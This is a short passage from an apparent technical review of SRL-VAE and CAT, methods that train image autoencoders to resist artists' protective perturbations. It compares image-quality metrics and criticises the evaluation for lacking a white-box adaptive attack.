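The training apparently did little harm to image quality. On unaltered photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, PSNR rose from 23.7 to 24.5, while LPIPS worsened slightly from 0.14 to 0.15. *CAT* (2025) also traces the effect of protective perturbations to distorted codes, and trains the autoencoder adversarially to correct them. Such training makes the model more reliable for developers, but it also weakens the protection that artists and photographers have added to their pictures.

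The main text of the SRL-VAE paper does not describe recomputing any attack on the new encoder. The improvement from 221.1 to 68.4 may therefore show only that existing perturbations fail when the encoder changes. The paper also reports that the new codes vary more smoothly when the image changes in two random directions, but this is weak evidence about adversarial changes. A white-box test would compute both the encoder attack and an output attack using SRL-VAE's own weights.
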